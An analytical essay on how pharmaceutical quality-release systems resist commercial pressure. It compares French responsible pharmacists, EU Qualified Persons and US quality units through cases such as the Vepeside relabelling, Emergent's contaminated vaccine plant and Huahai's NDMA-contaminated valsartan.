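Between November 2002 and January 2003, workers at the factory stuck new labels on 100,600 expired ampoules, enough for 20,120 boxes. The labels completely covered the batch numbers and expiry dates printed on the glass. The workers relabelled three old batches as a single new one, numbered 001, with an expiry date of December 2005. This extended the drug's expiry date by as much as four years, although its marketing authorisation allowed a total shelf life of three.

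In January 2003, the company's responsible pharmacist signed a certificate of analysis for the new batch that gave a false manufacturing date of December 2002. The certificate was meant for distributors, among others. He signed the batch's release in April, and the company had sold about 3,500 boxes by the end of October 2003.

Inspectors from the medicines agency discovered the relabelling in April 2005, when they found the old dates under the labels of ampoules in the factory's store of reference samples. The company then selling the drug recalled the batch at the agency's request. The agency tested samples and found no defect likely to have endangered patients. It filed disciplinary complaints against two pharmacists that November. The chamber's ruling, Ordre national des pharmaciens' *Décision n°373-D* (2007), identifies them only by letters.

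The responsible pharmacist admitted that he had known all about the relabelling. He said the general manager had driven it for purely financial reasons and had ordered him to release the batch. He said he had objected out loud and believed for a time that the manager had dropped the plan. Meanwhile, orders went out to staff who did not report to him. When the boxes came to him for release, he gave in because he was afraid of losing his job.

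He also pleaded inexperience, having held the post for only a few months when the relabelling began. This is not very convincing, since he had been the site's quality manager and stand-in responsible pharmacist since 1999.

The chamber banned him from practising pharmacy for two years, and he appealed. The Order's national council upheld the ban in *Décision n°374-D* (Ordre national des pharmaciens, 2008). It held that even if his account was true, "simple oral warnings" (*simples avertissements oraux*) were not enough, and he should have objected in writing and reported the disagreement to the agency under article R.5124-36. He said his tests had shown the drug was stable, but he produced no record of them. The council added that no test could have justified releasing a batch past its authorised shelf life.

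The ban ran from September 2008 to August 2010, more than five years after he signed the release. It covered all pharmacy work, so he could not take a less senior job as a pharmacist elsewhere, as he had been doing at the time of the first hearing.

The ruling gives the duty to report practical force, because a responsible pharmacist who objects only in conversation now has a weak excuse. But the duty did not keep Vepeside off the market. The pharmacist could have refused to sign or written to the agency but did neither, and the agency found out from an inspection two years later. A pharmacist who fears dismissal may also fear that reporting to the agency will get them dismissed sooner.

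### What happened to the general manager

The general manager was a pharmacist too. He held shares in the group and was the responsible pharmacist of the sister company that marketed Vepeside. The company had a pharmacist in top management, as the French rule required, but he had a direct financial interest in selling the expired stock.

He denied everything and suggested that the others had conspired against him. He had told inspectors he had not visited the factory for three years, then admitted at the hearing that he went there twice a month. The company's organisation charts listed him as its general manager and industrial director.

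The chamber did not need to establish that he gave the order. He was responsible for tracking the batches his company sold, so ignorance of them would itself have been a flagrant lack of care. The chamber also banned him for two years, and he did not appeal. The other pharmacist produced two witness statements that the order had come from the manager, but only later.

This reasoning is close to the Park doctrine, since the chamber did not have to prove what the manager knew. But the chamber did find a lack of care, which US prosecutors may not need to show.

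The responsible pharmacist thought it unfair that he received the same penalty as the man he accused of ordering the fraud. The chamber accepted that the two had not done the same things but considered the same ban appropriate. A third senior figure, a doctor who chaired and ran the holding company, was not a defendant. The Order could not have disciplined him, since its chambers deal with pharmacists. Neither decision records a penalty for him or a finding that he knew of the fraud.

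### When the pharmacist runs the business

Two pharmacists disagreed about an illegal batch in Vepeside, at least by one man's account, but in a later French case the responsible pharmacist had nobody to disagree with. He made an antimalarial called Cospherunat in his own laboratory and exported it to Ivory Coast and Congo. It had no marketing authorisation in France, and the laboratory had never had permission to make medicines other than herbal ones. According to the Ordre national des pharmaciens' *Décision n°2301-D* (2016), the agency said he had admitted to making more than eight million capsules.

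He described pressure from African governments rather than fear of dismissal. He said they had pressed him to take over production because of an urgent need for the drug, and that he did not want to abandon his partners there. The World Health Organization alerted the French agency, whose inspectors found a weak quality system and unchecked raw materials. The agency also alleged that the capsules contained too little artesunate, one of their two active ingredients, but the disciplinary chamber that first heard the case did not consider this proven.

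In April 2016, a Paris criminal court gave him a twelve-month suspended prison sentence and a €10,000 fine for offences that included deceiving buyers about goods in a way that endangered health. The disciplinary chamber had already banned him from pharmacy for three years, one of them suspended. The national council annulled that ruling because it did not list the chamber's president among the members who had sat, and then took up the case itself.

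Neither French law nor the EU directive requires the responsible pharmacist to be independent of the owner. Corporate rank helps a certifier resist other managers, but it offers little protection when the certifier wants to ship the product.

### Thiotepa: a criminal case against managers

In another French case over expired cancer drugs, the courts punished the managers. Genopharm distributed thiotepa, which treats bladder, ovarian and breast cancer and some childhood cancers. In 2011 the drug's German manufacturer told the authorities that expired vials were in circulation. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Thiotépa périmé*, Genopharm had distributed 96,829 non-compliant vials since February 2007, mainly in France, and the agency's tests found too little of the active ingredient.

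Genopharm's Swiss subsidiary, Alkopharma, packed and labelled the vials. It was having trouble selling its stock, and its logistics manager changed the expiry dates on some batches, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Bras de fer judiciaire autour de l'anticancéreux Thiotépa*. In June 2016 a Swiss court fined her, and fined the head of the company for failing to supervise her.

A Paris court later convicted the same man and his nephew, both former Genopharm directors. The uncle received a 12-month suspended prison sentence and a €30,000 fine, and the nephew received a six-month suspended sentence and a €15,000 fine. The court also banned both from the pharmaceutical industry for five years. The uncle's lawyers said he would appeal.

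The five-year industry bans are longer than the two-year pharmacy bans in the Vepeside case, although the frauds were similar. This may be because the thiotepa was weaker than it should have been, whereas the Vepeside samples passed their tests. The number of vials and the length of time may also have mattered. But the investigators could not establish whether the weakness came from the vials' age or from the manufacturer, and no expert could link a patient's decline to the vials.

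The press reports do not describe either director as a responsible pharmacist or mention who signed for the vials. French criminal law could therefore hold managers liable for their own conduct, much as US law can when prosecutors have evidence of deceit.

### Geymonat and the children's suppositories

Italy's best-known case of this kind also concerns managers. A pharmacist in Rome reported that suppositories of Ozopulmin, a respiratory medicine for babies and children, had a suspicious consistency. In June 2013 the police put three managers of its maker, Geymonat, under house arrest.

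Investigators alleged that the company had fallen out with its supplier of the active ingredient and could not get any more. It kept producing to protect its market share, according to Fedaiisf's *The crisis, when cuts cut lives*, an article republished by a federation of Italian drug representatives. Three batches, totalling 35,000 packs, went on sale with a false or ineffective ingredient. Blitz Quotidiano's *Falso farmaco bimbi* quotes a newspaper report that somebody had falsified data in the factory's laboratory to make this possible. Cecconi, Baroni and colleagues, a group of Italian MPs, told parliament that the substitute could imitate the real ingredient in tests.

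These were accusations at the time of the arrests, not a court's findings. The agency had withdrawn the medicine a year earlier as a precaution.

EU law required a QP to certify each of those batches, but the accounts of the arrests do not mention one. The Local's *Children's lives at risk from fake medicine* (2013) describes the accused as directors. A QP could have signed in good faith if the laboratory data were false and the substitute passed the tests, or could have known. If the allegations are true, the case is good evidence that certification failed as a check on commercial pressure, but it is little evidence of how Italy treats a QP who gives in to that pressure.

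Inspectors found serious GMP violations at Geymonat's Anagni plant in early September 2013. The agency suspected that other Geymonat medicines also contained less active ingredient than their labels stated, and banned the use of every unexpired batch from the plant. In October it suspended the manufacturing authorisation until the company fixed the problems, as AIFA (2013) announced.

### Sanctions in Denmark and the United Kingdom

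When a QP fails to do the job, the authority may find it simpler to act against the company. In 2017, Danish inspectors found that the QP of EuroPharma DK, which repackaged medicines, was not present to supervise staff or deal properly with management. The quality department was understaffed and handled deviations and complaints badly. *QP not present in Company*, a trade news item, reports that the authority suspended the company's manufacturing authorisation and withdrew a GMP certificate issued after an inspection that March. It mentions no separate penalty for the QP. A suspension stops every batch and penalises the owners, who could have hired more staff or insisted that the QP be present.

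In the UK, the Royal Society of Chemistry, the Royal Pharmaceutical Society and the Royal Society of Biology assess for the medicines regulator whether their members are eligible to be QPs. Their code, the *QP Code of Practice 2025* (Royal Society of Biology, 2025), asks QPs to make senior managers aware of its requirements, including the chief executive or head of the site where practical. A QP can then cite the code in an argument, but it does not oblige the managers to do anything.

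A brief search found no published case of a court or professional body punishing a UK QP over a certification. This is weak evidence that none exists. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Register of Eligible Qualified Persons* (2024) states that its online list is incomplete and that appearing on it is optional, so a name could be missing because of a sanction, a retirement or a preference for privacy.

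The UK regulator, the MHRA, secured the conviction of Kamlesh Vaghjiani, a former director of Kappin, who pleaded guilty to falsifying shelf-life data to get a medicine licensed. He received suspended prison sentences of eight and seven months, to run concurrently. MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data* calls the case the first successful UK prosecution of a manufacturer for this offence. The regulator does not describe him as a QP, and the fraud came before any batch decision, much as it did at Ranbaxy.

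### Why refusals leave little trace

A refusal to certify would be better evidence of a QP's independence than any of these cases, but the same brief search, which covered UK tribunals and Irish labour cases, found no such refusal. The closest example is the Vepeside pharmacist, who says he objected before he signed.

In 2023 Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, which rules on employment disputes, ordered the drug company Roche to pay €8,000 to a man it had penalised after he made a protected disclosure to the medicines regulator. The case did not involve a refusal to certify, but it shows what can happen to an employee who goes to the regulator. The adjudicator was also concerned that the former chief executive of the Irish subsidiary had tried to get staff to "agree on a version of events" before an inspection, according to The Irish Times' *Pharma giant Roche ordered to pay whistleblower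 €8,000 for penalising him* (2023). The law protected the whistleblower, but €8,000 is a small sum for Roche and would do little to reassure a QP who expected to lose their career for reporting a problem.

A refusal would not become public for several ordinary reasons. The batch never leaves quarantine, so no patient complains and no regulator orders a recall. The QP's register is not public and lists only certified batches. The directive does not require anyone to tell the authority about a refusal. If the company dismisses the QP and they settle, both sides may prefer to keep the terms confidential.

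Many refusals may not be recorded as refusals. A QP who doubts a batch can ask for another test or a longer investigation. Management may then scrap the batch because the customer has gone elsewhere or the remaining shelf life is too short to sell it, and the file will show a commercial decision.

The published cases are therefore a biased sample. They involve certifiers who gave in, or medicines that somebody caught after sale, and cannot be used to count how often a QP quietly stopped a bad batch. Published cases about US quality units have the same bias, because the units' rejections usually become public only when an inspector mentions them, as one did with the 17 batches of ranolazine at Mohali. A French responsible pharmacist who reports a disagreement creates a record outside the company, but article R.5124-36 does not require the agency to publish it.

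## Emergent and Zhejiang Huahai: the same factories under both systems

Refusals inside companies rarely become public, so another way to compare the two systems is to look at factories that supplied both the United States and the EU. Emergent BioSolutions contaminated a Covid-19 vaccine at its Baltimore plant in 2021, after a year of warnings about the site. Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, in eastern China, sold an ingredient for blood pressure tablets for about six years before anyone noticed that it contained a probable carcinogen.

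### Emergent: a plant its own managers doubted

Emergent makes medicines under contract for other companies. In May 2020 the US government awarded it $628 million to help make Covid vaccines. That July it agreed to produce the active substance of two vaccines, one for Johnson & Johnson ($482 million) and one for AstraZeneca ($174 million). Each vaccine consists of a modified virus, so a plant that makes both has to keep the two viruses apart.

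Most of what is known about the inside of the plant comes from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Congressional staff wrote it for two Democratic committee chairs, and it strongly criticizes the Trump administration for awarding the contract. But it relies largely on the companies' own emails.

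The warnings began before the contract. In April 2020 a government audit found "inadequate quality unit oversight" at the plant. According to Endpoints News' *FDA inspection of Emergent's Baltimore site in 2020 raises new questions*, an FDA inspection the same month found that the quality unit's responsibilities were not in writing or not fully followed. In June the FDA told Emergent it did not consider the plant ready for commercial operations.

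When a colleague asked whether the quality group had room to improve, Sean Kirk, the executive in charge of manufacturing, privately called that "a huge understatement" and said he had been warning senior executives for a few years. A month later he told AstraZeneca that Emergent was "confident" in the plant's basic quality systems. Commercial production of AstraZeneca's vaccine started in late July, with some of the faults still uncorrected.

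Emergent's customers also had doubts. An AstraZeneca employee pointed out that production would start "very soon" in a plant the FDA considered unprepared. In October, less than two weeks before the planned start, a Johnson & Johnson employee listed mould, damaged floors and overcrowded equipment. The company's executives decided on 19 November to go ahead, although their compliance director had raised concerns about Emergent's limited experience.

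Johnson & Johnson was to pay Emergent $2.5 million per batch in the first year. But Emergent did not always lose its fee when a batch was rejected. AstraZeneca reported paying more than $21 million for 18 batches that never became usable vaccine. This suggests the pressure was mainly to start early and run the plant at full capacity. The House Select Subcommittee does not describe any executive ordering the quality unit to approve a particular bad batch.

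### How one vaccine got into the other

Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological medicines, described the sequence of events in a memo, *Assessment of certain Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine Batches* (2021). Emergent made AstraZeneca's vaccine in one part of the building and the vaccine of Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, in another. In December 2020 the two areas began to share a room for weighing raw materials. Full production that month also increased waste, and from January until 8 February 2021 workers took some of AstraZeneca's waste through the shared room. Marks concluded that the most probable cause of the contamination was that this waste contaminated the liquid in which Janssen's cells were to grow.

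FDA inspectors watched the plant's security footage in April. Their Form 483, which the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published as an exhibit, describes workers dragging unsealed bags of waste across the floor and squashing them by hand next to raw materials. One employee entered both production areas on 19 different days but logged only one shower.

The first of the nine observations concerns Emergent's investigation of the contamination. On 4 February an operator had entered both production areas and then weighed the ingredients for the batch of liquid that Emergent suspected. Emergent did not consider this operator in its investigation, or thoroughly review how other staff had moved around the building. It had also done no extra cleaning.

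Emergent had released other material without the required investigation. On 10 March it released a batch of active substance that had been in the freezer on a day when staff logged a repair to a ripped bag. Nobody had opened a deviation to find out whether the tear affected the product.

### The quality staff and the missing hold tags

Some of the clearest warnings came from the quality unit. In September 2020 the plant's senior director of quality sent executives a document saying "Our risk is high!" and conceding that the site lacked maturity in commercial GMP. That November an outside consultant told Emergent "very loudly" that some of its work did not comply. The House Select Subcommittee could not tell whether the company took any immediate steps in response.

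The plant's senior director of quality changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021, and Emergent's global head of quality changed twice between November 2020 and October 2021. AstraZeneca's representatives called this turnover uncommon among contract manufacturers. The subcommittee does not explain why each person left, so the turnover is not evidence that Emergent removed people for objecting. But a new head of quality knows the plant less well and has less standing to delay production.

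FDA staff were due to tour the plant on 11 February 2021, the last day of a visit. About an hour before the tour, employees removed bright yellow "hold" tags, which marked a possible quality problem, from two containers of Johnson & Johnson's active substance. They put the tags back by the end of the evening. A consultant who had been there wrote four days later that the purpose, as the consultant understood it, was "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers.

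The senior director of quality, a quality assurance manager, a senior manager in quality systems and the head of manufacturing operations all knew the tags had been removed. The hold itself seems to have continued, since the tags went back on. This was concealment from the regulator rather than a release under pressure, and the people with the authority to hold the product knew about it.

### Who stopped the vaccine

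Emergent's own controls did stop some bad product. Between October and November 2020, the company aborted or rejected seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because they were contaminated with microbes.

Emergent's controls did not catch the cross-contamination. Johnson & Johnson detected an out-of-specification result on 5 March 2021, and further tests identified AstraZeneca's virus. Johnson & Johnson told Emergent on 16 March and the FDA on 26 March. Section 211.22 requires a company to check what a contractor makes for it, and Johnson & Johnson's check worked in this case. The documents do not show which Johnson & Johnson department found the problem.

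The FDA had unusual control over the other batches because it had not yet authorised the plant to supply the vaccine. Nothing made there could be used in the United States without the agency's agreement. Johnson & Johnson could not rule out contamination in four batches made under the same conditions as the ruined one. In June 2021 Marks declared all four unsuitable and recommended that the company discard them.

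He approved two earlier batches, although the plant had not fully complied with GMP when it made them. Both batches had tested within specification, and Emergent had made them before the waste began to pass through the shared room. He also took the public health emergency into account. Before exporting the batches, the companies had to let the FDA share its findings about the plant with foreign regulators. Other countries therefore got more information about these two batches than American hospitals had received about the exempted Intas drugs.

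In May 2021 the EU, Canada and South Africa were withholding doses from the plant for safety testing, according to Axios' *Countries testing J&J vaccine doses after contamination at Baltimore plant* (2021). In June the medicines authorities of Belgium and the Netherlands, which were responsible for the vaccine's batch release in the EU, recommended not releasing batches whose active substance was made around the time of the contamination. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced this as a precaution. According to EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine Janssen*, the contaminated batch was never intended for the EU, and batches already released there were unaffected.

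The agency said the precaution ruled out 17 million doses, according to Reuters' *EU says J&J to miss vaccine supply target in second quarter*. Johnson & Johnson had delivered only about 12 million doses to the EU by then and was due to deliver 55 million by the end of June.

Under EU law, a QP had to certify those 17 million doses before they could be released, but the EMA does not mention one. The QP may already have been holding the doses, or may have been ready to certify them until the authorities intervened. The case is therefore good evidence that European regulators can stop a batch, but it does not show whether the QP would have stopped this one.

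The two regulators reasoned in much the same way. Both excluded product made at around the time of the contamination and accepted other batches that they judged to be unaffected. One trade headline, European Pharmaceutical Review's *Janssen COVID-19 vaccine one regulator blocks use another promotes it*, nonetheless presented them as opposites.

### The doses lost, and the executives

Early reports put the loss at 15 million doses, the yield of the one contaminated batch. The total kept growing. By May 2022 the House Select Subcommittee had counted about:

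- 240 million doses destroyed because of poor quality control in late 2020 and early 2021;
- 60 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine that expired in quarantine;
- 90 million doses from batches that failed after production resumed in August 2021.

In August 2022, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis added another 135 million doses to its count, for a total of 525 million (*Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions*, 2022). Most of these doses existed only as bulk substance, not as filled vials. The FDA did clear about 180 million doses made before the shutdown.

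The 90 million and 135 million doses together account for all 15 batches that Emergent made after it restarted, so the repaired plant produced no usable batches in that period. In its *Initial Response to the Form FDA 483* (2021), Emergent had promised that independent outside experts would certify every vaccine batch. Certification can keep bad batches off the market, but it cannot make the plant produce good ones. The FDA later required similar certification at Mohali.

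The subcommittee's staff found that Emergent's senior executives received millions of dollars in raises and bonuses while vaccine was going to waste. The government ended its contract with Emergent in November 2021, after paying $330 million. It terminated the contract for convenience rather than for default, which avoided a long legal battle.

The staff report mentions no penalty against an individual as of May 2022. The Park doctrine could in principle apply to any product that crossed state lines, because Marks found that the plant had breached GMP. But the usual five-year limit for charges over shipments in spring 2021 ran out in spring 2026.

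### Valsartan: a cheaper process and a new impurity

Valsartan lowers blood pressure, and many patients take it every day for years. Huahai made the active ingredient and sold it to companies that turned it into tablets for Europe, the United States and elsewhere.

In November 2011 Huahai approved a new way of making valsartan with a different solvent. It wanted a better process, a higher yield and lower costs, according to the warning letter that followed seven years later, FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018). The new process also created N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which causes cancer in animals and probably does so in humans. EMA's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains the chemistry:

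1. The process uses a solvent called dimethylformamide, which can break down into dimethylamine.
2. Later, the manufacturer adds sodium nitrite to destroy leftover azide, one of the reagents.
3. In acid or heat, the nitrite and the dimethylamine form NDMA.

Each step was ordinary chemistry with a legitimate purpose. The danger came from combining the steps, and a chemist could see it only by considering a solvent's breakdown products.

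On 6 June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents. The peak was NDMA. Regulators learned of it that month, and recalls began in Europe and the United States in July.

The EMA estimated that, in the worst case, there would be 29.5 extra cancers among every 100,000 patients who took Huahai's valsartan, or about one in 3,400 (Spinei, 2019, *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*). The limit European regulators later adopted for nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA, allows one extra cancer per 100,000 patients over a lifetime of treatment.

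### What the FDA held against Huahai's quality unit

The FDA inspected Huahai in July and August 2018. The inspectors wrote that the quality unit lacked written procedures and "the authority and responsibility" to ensure a thorough investigation of every critical deviation (Brennan, 2018, *Third Form 483 Surfaces for China Company at Center of Valsartan Contamination*). The FDA put the factory on import alert on 28 September and sent the warning letter two months later.

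The first violation in the letter is the quality unit's failure to ensure that complaints were investigated and resolved. Huahai had concluded that only one of its valsartan processes produced NDMA. The FDA then tested samples and found NDMA in batches made by another process, which did not use the suspect solvent. Huahai had not properly considered whether shared equipment or recycled solvent could have carried the impurity over.

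The letter also describes earlier signs. Test printouts from 2012, when Huahai was validating the new process, show at least one unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would appear. Huahai told inspectors it had known of such a peak but took it for noise. Two batches of half-finished valsartan also failed a test for an unknown impurity. Huahai planned to identify the impurity but never did, and it reprocessed the batches and released them for further production.

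The second violation concerns change control, the procedure for assessing a process change before adopting it. Huahai had not adequately considered whether the new process could form toxic impurities, or whether it needed new tests to detect them. The company replied that predicting NDMA would have taken "an extra dimension over current industry practice". The FDA answered that common industry practice may fall short of GMP, and that Huahai was responsible for the quality of what it made.

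Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* noted that this was harsher than the agency leadership's earlier statements about whether the company could have known. The FDA had inspected the plant in November 2016 and May 2017 and found quality defects (Brennan 2018, *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall*). Neither inspection led to the discovery of the NDMA.

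Huahai fairly points out that other manufacturers' valsartan also contained NDMA, although the FDA measured much higher levels in Huahai's. The EMA's *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* acknowledges that nobody had previously recognised nitrosamines as potential impurities in this group of drugs. But the FDA did not need to show that Huahai should have predicted NDMA in 2011, because a laboratory has to identify any peak it cannot explain.

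The FDA closed the warning letter in November 2021, three years after sending it (FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2021)).

### Why QPs kept signing

For six years, QPs in Europe certified tablets made with this valsartan, and quality units in the United States approved them. Both checked each batch against a specification that did not include a test for NDMA.

In 2018, the test for leftover solvents in the ingredient revealed NDMA by accident, as an unidentified peak. But a QP who saw only a report that the listed solvents were within their limits would not have known about such a peak. Testing the strength of the finished tablets could not have revealed the NDMA. The default European limit for a nitrosamine without its own safety data is 18 nanograms a day, or about one part in 18 million of a 320 mg dose of valsartan. A test of whether a tablet contains between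 95 and 105 percent of the stated amount of active ingredient is far too insensitive to detect that. The EU's import retest was unlikely to help, because it covers what the marketing authorisation specifies.

A QP could in theory have questioned the process as well as the test results, but the QP worked for a tablet maker that often did not know how its supplier made the ingredient. Ingredient makers seldom disclose their complete synthesis to customers, according to *Valsartan*, an article for GMP specialists. European rules let the supplier show the confidential details to regulators instead. A European body then issues a certificate for the ingredient, and the tablet maker relies on it.

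The QP also has to ensure that the company has audited its suppliers, but audits have limits. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), a trade group for makers of non-prescription medicines complained that some suppliers refuse audits, restrict access to documents, make several customers inspect at once or charge fees such as £5,000 a visit. The group also wrote that a medicine's owner "needs to be able to rely fully" on the ingredient supplier. A QP at such a company could mistakenly certify a batch in good faith, even with every document in order.

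Neither more independence from management nor a stronger personal penalty would have helped this QP, unless the penalty made QPs so cautious that they refused ingredients whose full synthesis they could not see. Such refusals would have stopped the supply of a large share of Europe's generic medicines.

### The European review of lessons learnt

The EU began a formal review of valsartan in July 2018 and extended it to related drugs that September. The review ended in April 2019, and companies then had two years to check their processes, test for nitrosamines and keep them below set limits.

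Regulators then examined their own part in the failure. Their June 2020 report found that companies that buy ingredients may lack sufficient oversight of their suppliers, according to PharmTech's *Tackling Serious Impurities*. A main recommendation was that ingredient makers record how they developed a process and show inspectors that they had controlled its risks (Citeline's *The EU's Top Valsartan Lesson*). An inspector could then ask why a company had chosen a solvent and what other chemicals that solvent might form.

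The regulators had also struggled to find the affected tablets. O'Donnell explained in a presentation published by the EMA that they had no central database linking ingredient makers to finished medicines, and that companies could not readily tell them which batches contained which lot of valsartan. A QP had signed for each of those batches, which identified who was responsible for it but did not help regulators locate the ingredient.

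EFPIA, the industry's main trade federation, blamed the system less. In its comments to the EMA, it argued that the international guideline on impurities that damage DNA would have prevented the problem if Huahai had applied it properly, but acknowledged that the guideline did not exist when companies developed these drugs. EFPIA's members had an interest in treating valsartan as one supplier's mistake, because treating it as a failure of the system would have meant more work for all of them.

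Later events favour the regulators' view, since the hazard was clearly not confined to one factory and people found more of it once they had a reason to look. In September 2019 the regulators asked companies to assess every medicine with a chemically made active ingredient, test those at risk and fix any that contained nitrosamines. They later extended this to biological medicines, where the risk proved low. Ranitidine, a common heartburn drug, also turned out to contain NDMA, and the EU suspended it in 2020. By April 2025 regulators had carried out most of the recommendations, according to the EMA.

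### Yielding to pressure and missing an unspecified hazard

| | Emergent's vaccine | Huahai's valsartan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Virus from another vaccine | NDMA from a new process |
| Did existing rules cover it? | Yes, and managers knew the plant was breaking them | No test for NDMA, but a duty to investigate unknown peaks |
| Early signs | Written warnings from April 2020 | Unidentified peaks from 2012 |
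| Who found it | Johnson & Johnson, the customer | A customer |
| Who acted in the EU | Belgian and Dutch authorities | Regulators, through an EU review |
| What would have helped | Someone able and willing to delay production | Someone with the task of looking for new hazards |

We can tell these failures apart by imagining an approver who cannot be dismissed and has no stake in sales, but knows only what the real one knew. At Emergent, this approver could have refused to start production in July 2020, because the reasons to refuse were already in writing. A QP with the same independence would still have certified the valsartan tablets.

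Huahai's quality unit falls between the two. It had no test for NDMA, but it had unexplained peaks and a duty to explain them. An independent and curious head of quality might have caught the problem in 2012. The FDA's letter contains no evidence that a manager pressed the laboratory to dismiss a peak as noise, though identifying it would have taken time and might have threatened a cheaper process. A failure to act looks more like ignorance when the certifier is further from where the evidence arises.

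In both cases, a customer's check found a fault that the manufacturer had missed. Each customer also wanted the product, but its own name was on the medicine and it had less reason to trust the factory's explanation. Neither discovery depended on whether the law required a quality unit or a QP.

The two factories allow only a limited comparison of the systems. The contaminated vaccine batch was not destined for Europe, so no European QP had to decide on it. The FDA could block Emergent's vaccine in advance only because it had not yet authorised the plant, and it has no such power over most routine batches. Both systems missed the same hazard in valsartan for the same reason. Both cases, like the published sanctions against QPs, are known only because something went wrong.

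## Which arrangement better resists commercial pressure

On paper, France's responsible pharmacist is best placed to resist an employer who wants to ship a doubtful batch, and an ordinary Qualified Person (QP) is somewhat better placed than a US quality unit. The Park doctrine is the only one of the four arrangements aimed directly at the executives who apply the pressure, though it gives nobody a new power to stop a batch. There is little evidence on how much these differences affect what companies ship, and the best of it comes from accounting.

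In the table below, an override means that management gets a batch released after the person who should approve it has refused.

| | US quality unit | Park doctrine | QP | French responsible pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a batch? | The unit, by rejecting it | Executives, who already had that power | The QP, by not certifying it | The pharmacist, by not releasing it |
| Who can dismiss that person? | Management, without telling the FDA | The board or the owners | The company, which must tell the authority at once if the change is unexpected | The company, which has a month to tell the agency who the successor is |
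| What does yielding cost them? | Usually nothing, unless prosecutors can show dishonesty | A fine, up to a year in prison and perhaps a ban from the industry, but very rarely | Possible suspension, depending on the country | A ban from pharmacy, and possibly civil and criminal liability |
| Who learns of an override? | The FDA, if an inspector or whistleblower finds it | Prosecutors, if someone refers the case | Perhaps nobody outside the company | The medicines agency, if the pharmacist obeys the duty to report |
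| Does the stop hold when the product is scarce? | The unit can still reject a batch, but the FDA may exempt the drug from an import ban | Officials can decide not to prosecute | Mostly, with an exception for critical medicines | As for the QP |

The quality unit and the QP have almost the same power to stop a batch, so the main differences are what happens to them if they give in to commercial pressure and who hears about a dispute.

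Dismissal is a weak point everywhere, and the European notice requirements apply only after the company has decided to replace the QP. An employer willing to wait can keep the replacement from counting as "unexpected" by letting the QP's contract expire.

Scarcity weakens Europe's controls on batch release too. When an authority declares a factory non-compliant with GMP, QPs normally cannot certify batches that depend on it. But *GMP Problems with critical Medicinal Products*, a trade news item about a Maltese factory, explains that the authority's statement can let QPs certify critical medicines in exceptional circumstances. The conditions include a documented risk assessment and a thorough risk-benefit assessment involving the manufacturers concerned. RAPS (2018) reported that the European Medicines Agency was consulting on guidance to help QPs release such batches.

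This resembles the FDA's exemptions for Intas, except that a QP has to assess the risk and sign before the batch leaves.

### Wosińska's proposal for a US Qualified Person

Marta Wosińska, a Brookings Institution economist who used to work at the FDA, wants the United States to adopt a version of the European arrangement. She proposed this in Brookings' *Rethinking manufacturing quality oversight for prescription drugs*, published on 8 October 2025, and presented the idea to the Senate Special Committee on Aging the same day. Every importer would have to designate a US-based qualified person to certify each batch before sale. The factory's own quality unit would keep its present job.

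Wosińska (2025) starts her argument with the price of generic medicines. Many common ones cost a pharmacy less than $1.50 for a month's supply, and makers save money by cutting quality staff or by giving the same people production and quality roles. She told the committee that whether to hold back a batch is often a judgement call, and that the maker of a low-margin drug has a strong incentive to release a questionable one. She describes the FDA's leniency during shortages as a "too important to fail" problem, and compares the agency to a traffic officer who gives speeding drivers warnings instead of fines.

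She thinks a US QP would review each batch from outside the factory, which should uncover more problems, and would have a personal reason not to approve a doubtful batch. She reports that conversations with current and former QPs "confirm that dynamic", but she does not say how many she spoke to or what they told her, and QPs have an interest in describing themselves as resistant to pressure.

Wosińska also asks why anyone would take such a job in a country as litigious as the United States. She answers that a company can't sell anything without a QP's certificate. Because the QP is personally liable for giving it, the company has to offer enough authority and independence for somebody to accept the post. If it doesn't, the QP will refuse to sign. Scarcity strengthens the QP's position over time, and a company that keeps losing QPs will disrupt its own supply and attract the regulator's attention.

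The weak point in this argument is that the law requires a QP's signature, but not that of any particular QP. If one refuses, the company can appoint another or hire a contractor. Suppose, for illustration, that each QP independently has a 20 percent chance of signing for a doubtful batch. A company that can ask five in turn has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding one who will. Retesting a sample until it passes creates the same problem, but a laboratory has to keep its failed results, while neither EU law nor Wosińska's proposal requires a central record of refusals.

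In practice, it is harder for a company to seek certification from another QP than to repeat a test. The second QP will probably ask why the first one refused, and people in a small profession talk to one another. A QP's leverage therefore depends on whether QPs expect one another to resist pressure, and that expectation is difficult to establish in a country that has never had QPs.

A company can also ignore the requirement. *Batch Release without a QP* reports that Spanish inspectors found a company that had released batches without its QP. A batch can physically ship without a certificate, so someone further along the supply chain has to ask for it.

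### Import testing, and what the proposal would cost

Wosińska pairs the certifier with a European-style retest of each imported batch. She leans towards exempting countries whose inspections the FDA already relies on, which would concentrate the burden on India and China. Several choices are left to Congress:

- Batches could wait in the United States until the results arrive, as they generally do in the EU. The sample would then reflect the effects of transport, but the company would have to pay for warehouse space.
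- Importers could use their own laboratories, or the law could insist on independent ones, which the FDA would then have to inspect.
- Factories with a clean record in unannounced inspections and earlier tests could test less often.
- The FDA could license QPs itself or accredit another body to do it. She suggests the US Pharmacopeia, which writes the official standards for testing medicines.

The retest also helps the certifier resist pressure, though her paper does not say so explicitly. A QP who has only the factory's records can later claim that they looked fine, but one who signs after a second laboratory has reported a failure leaves evidence that outsiders can find.

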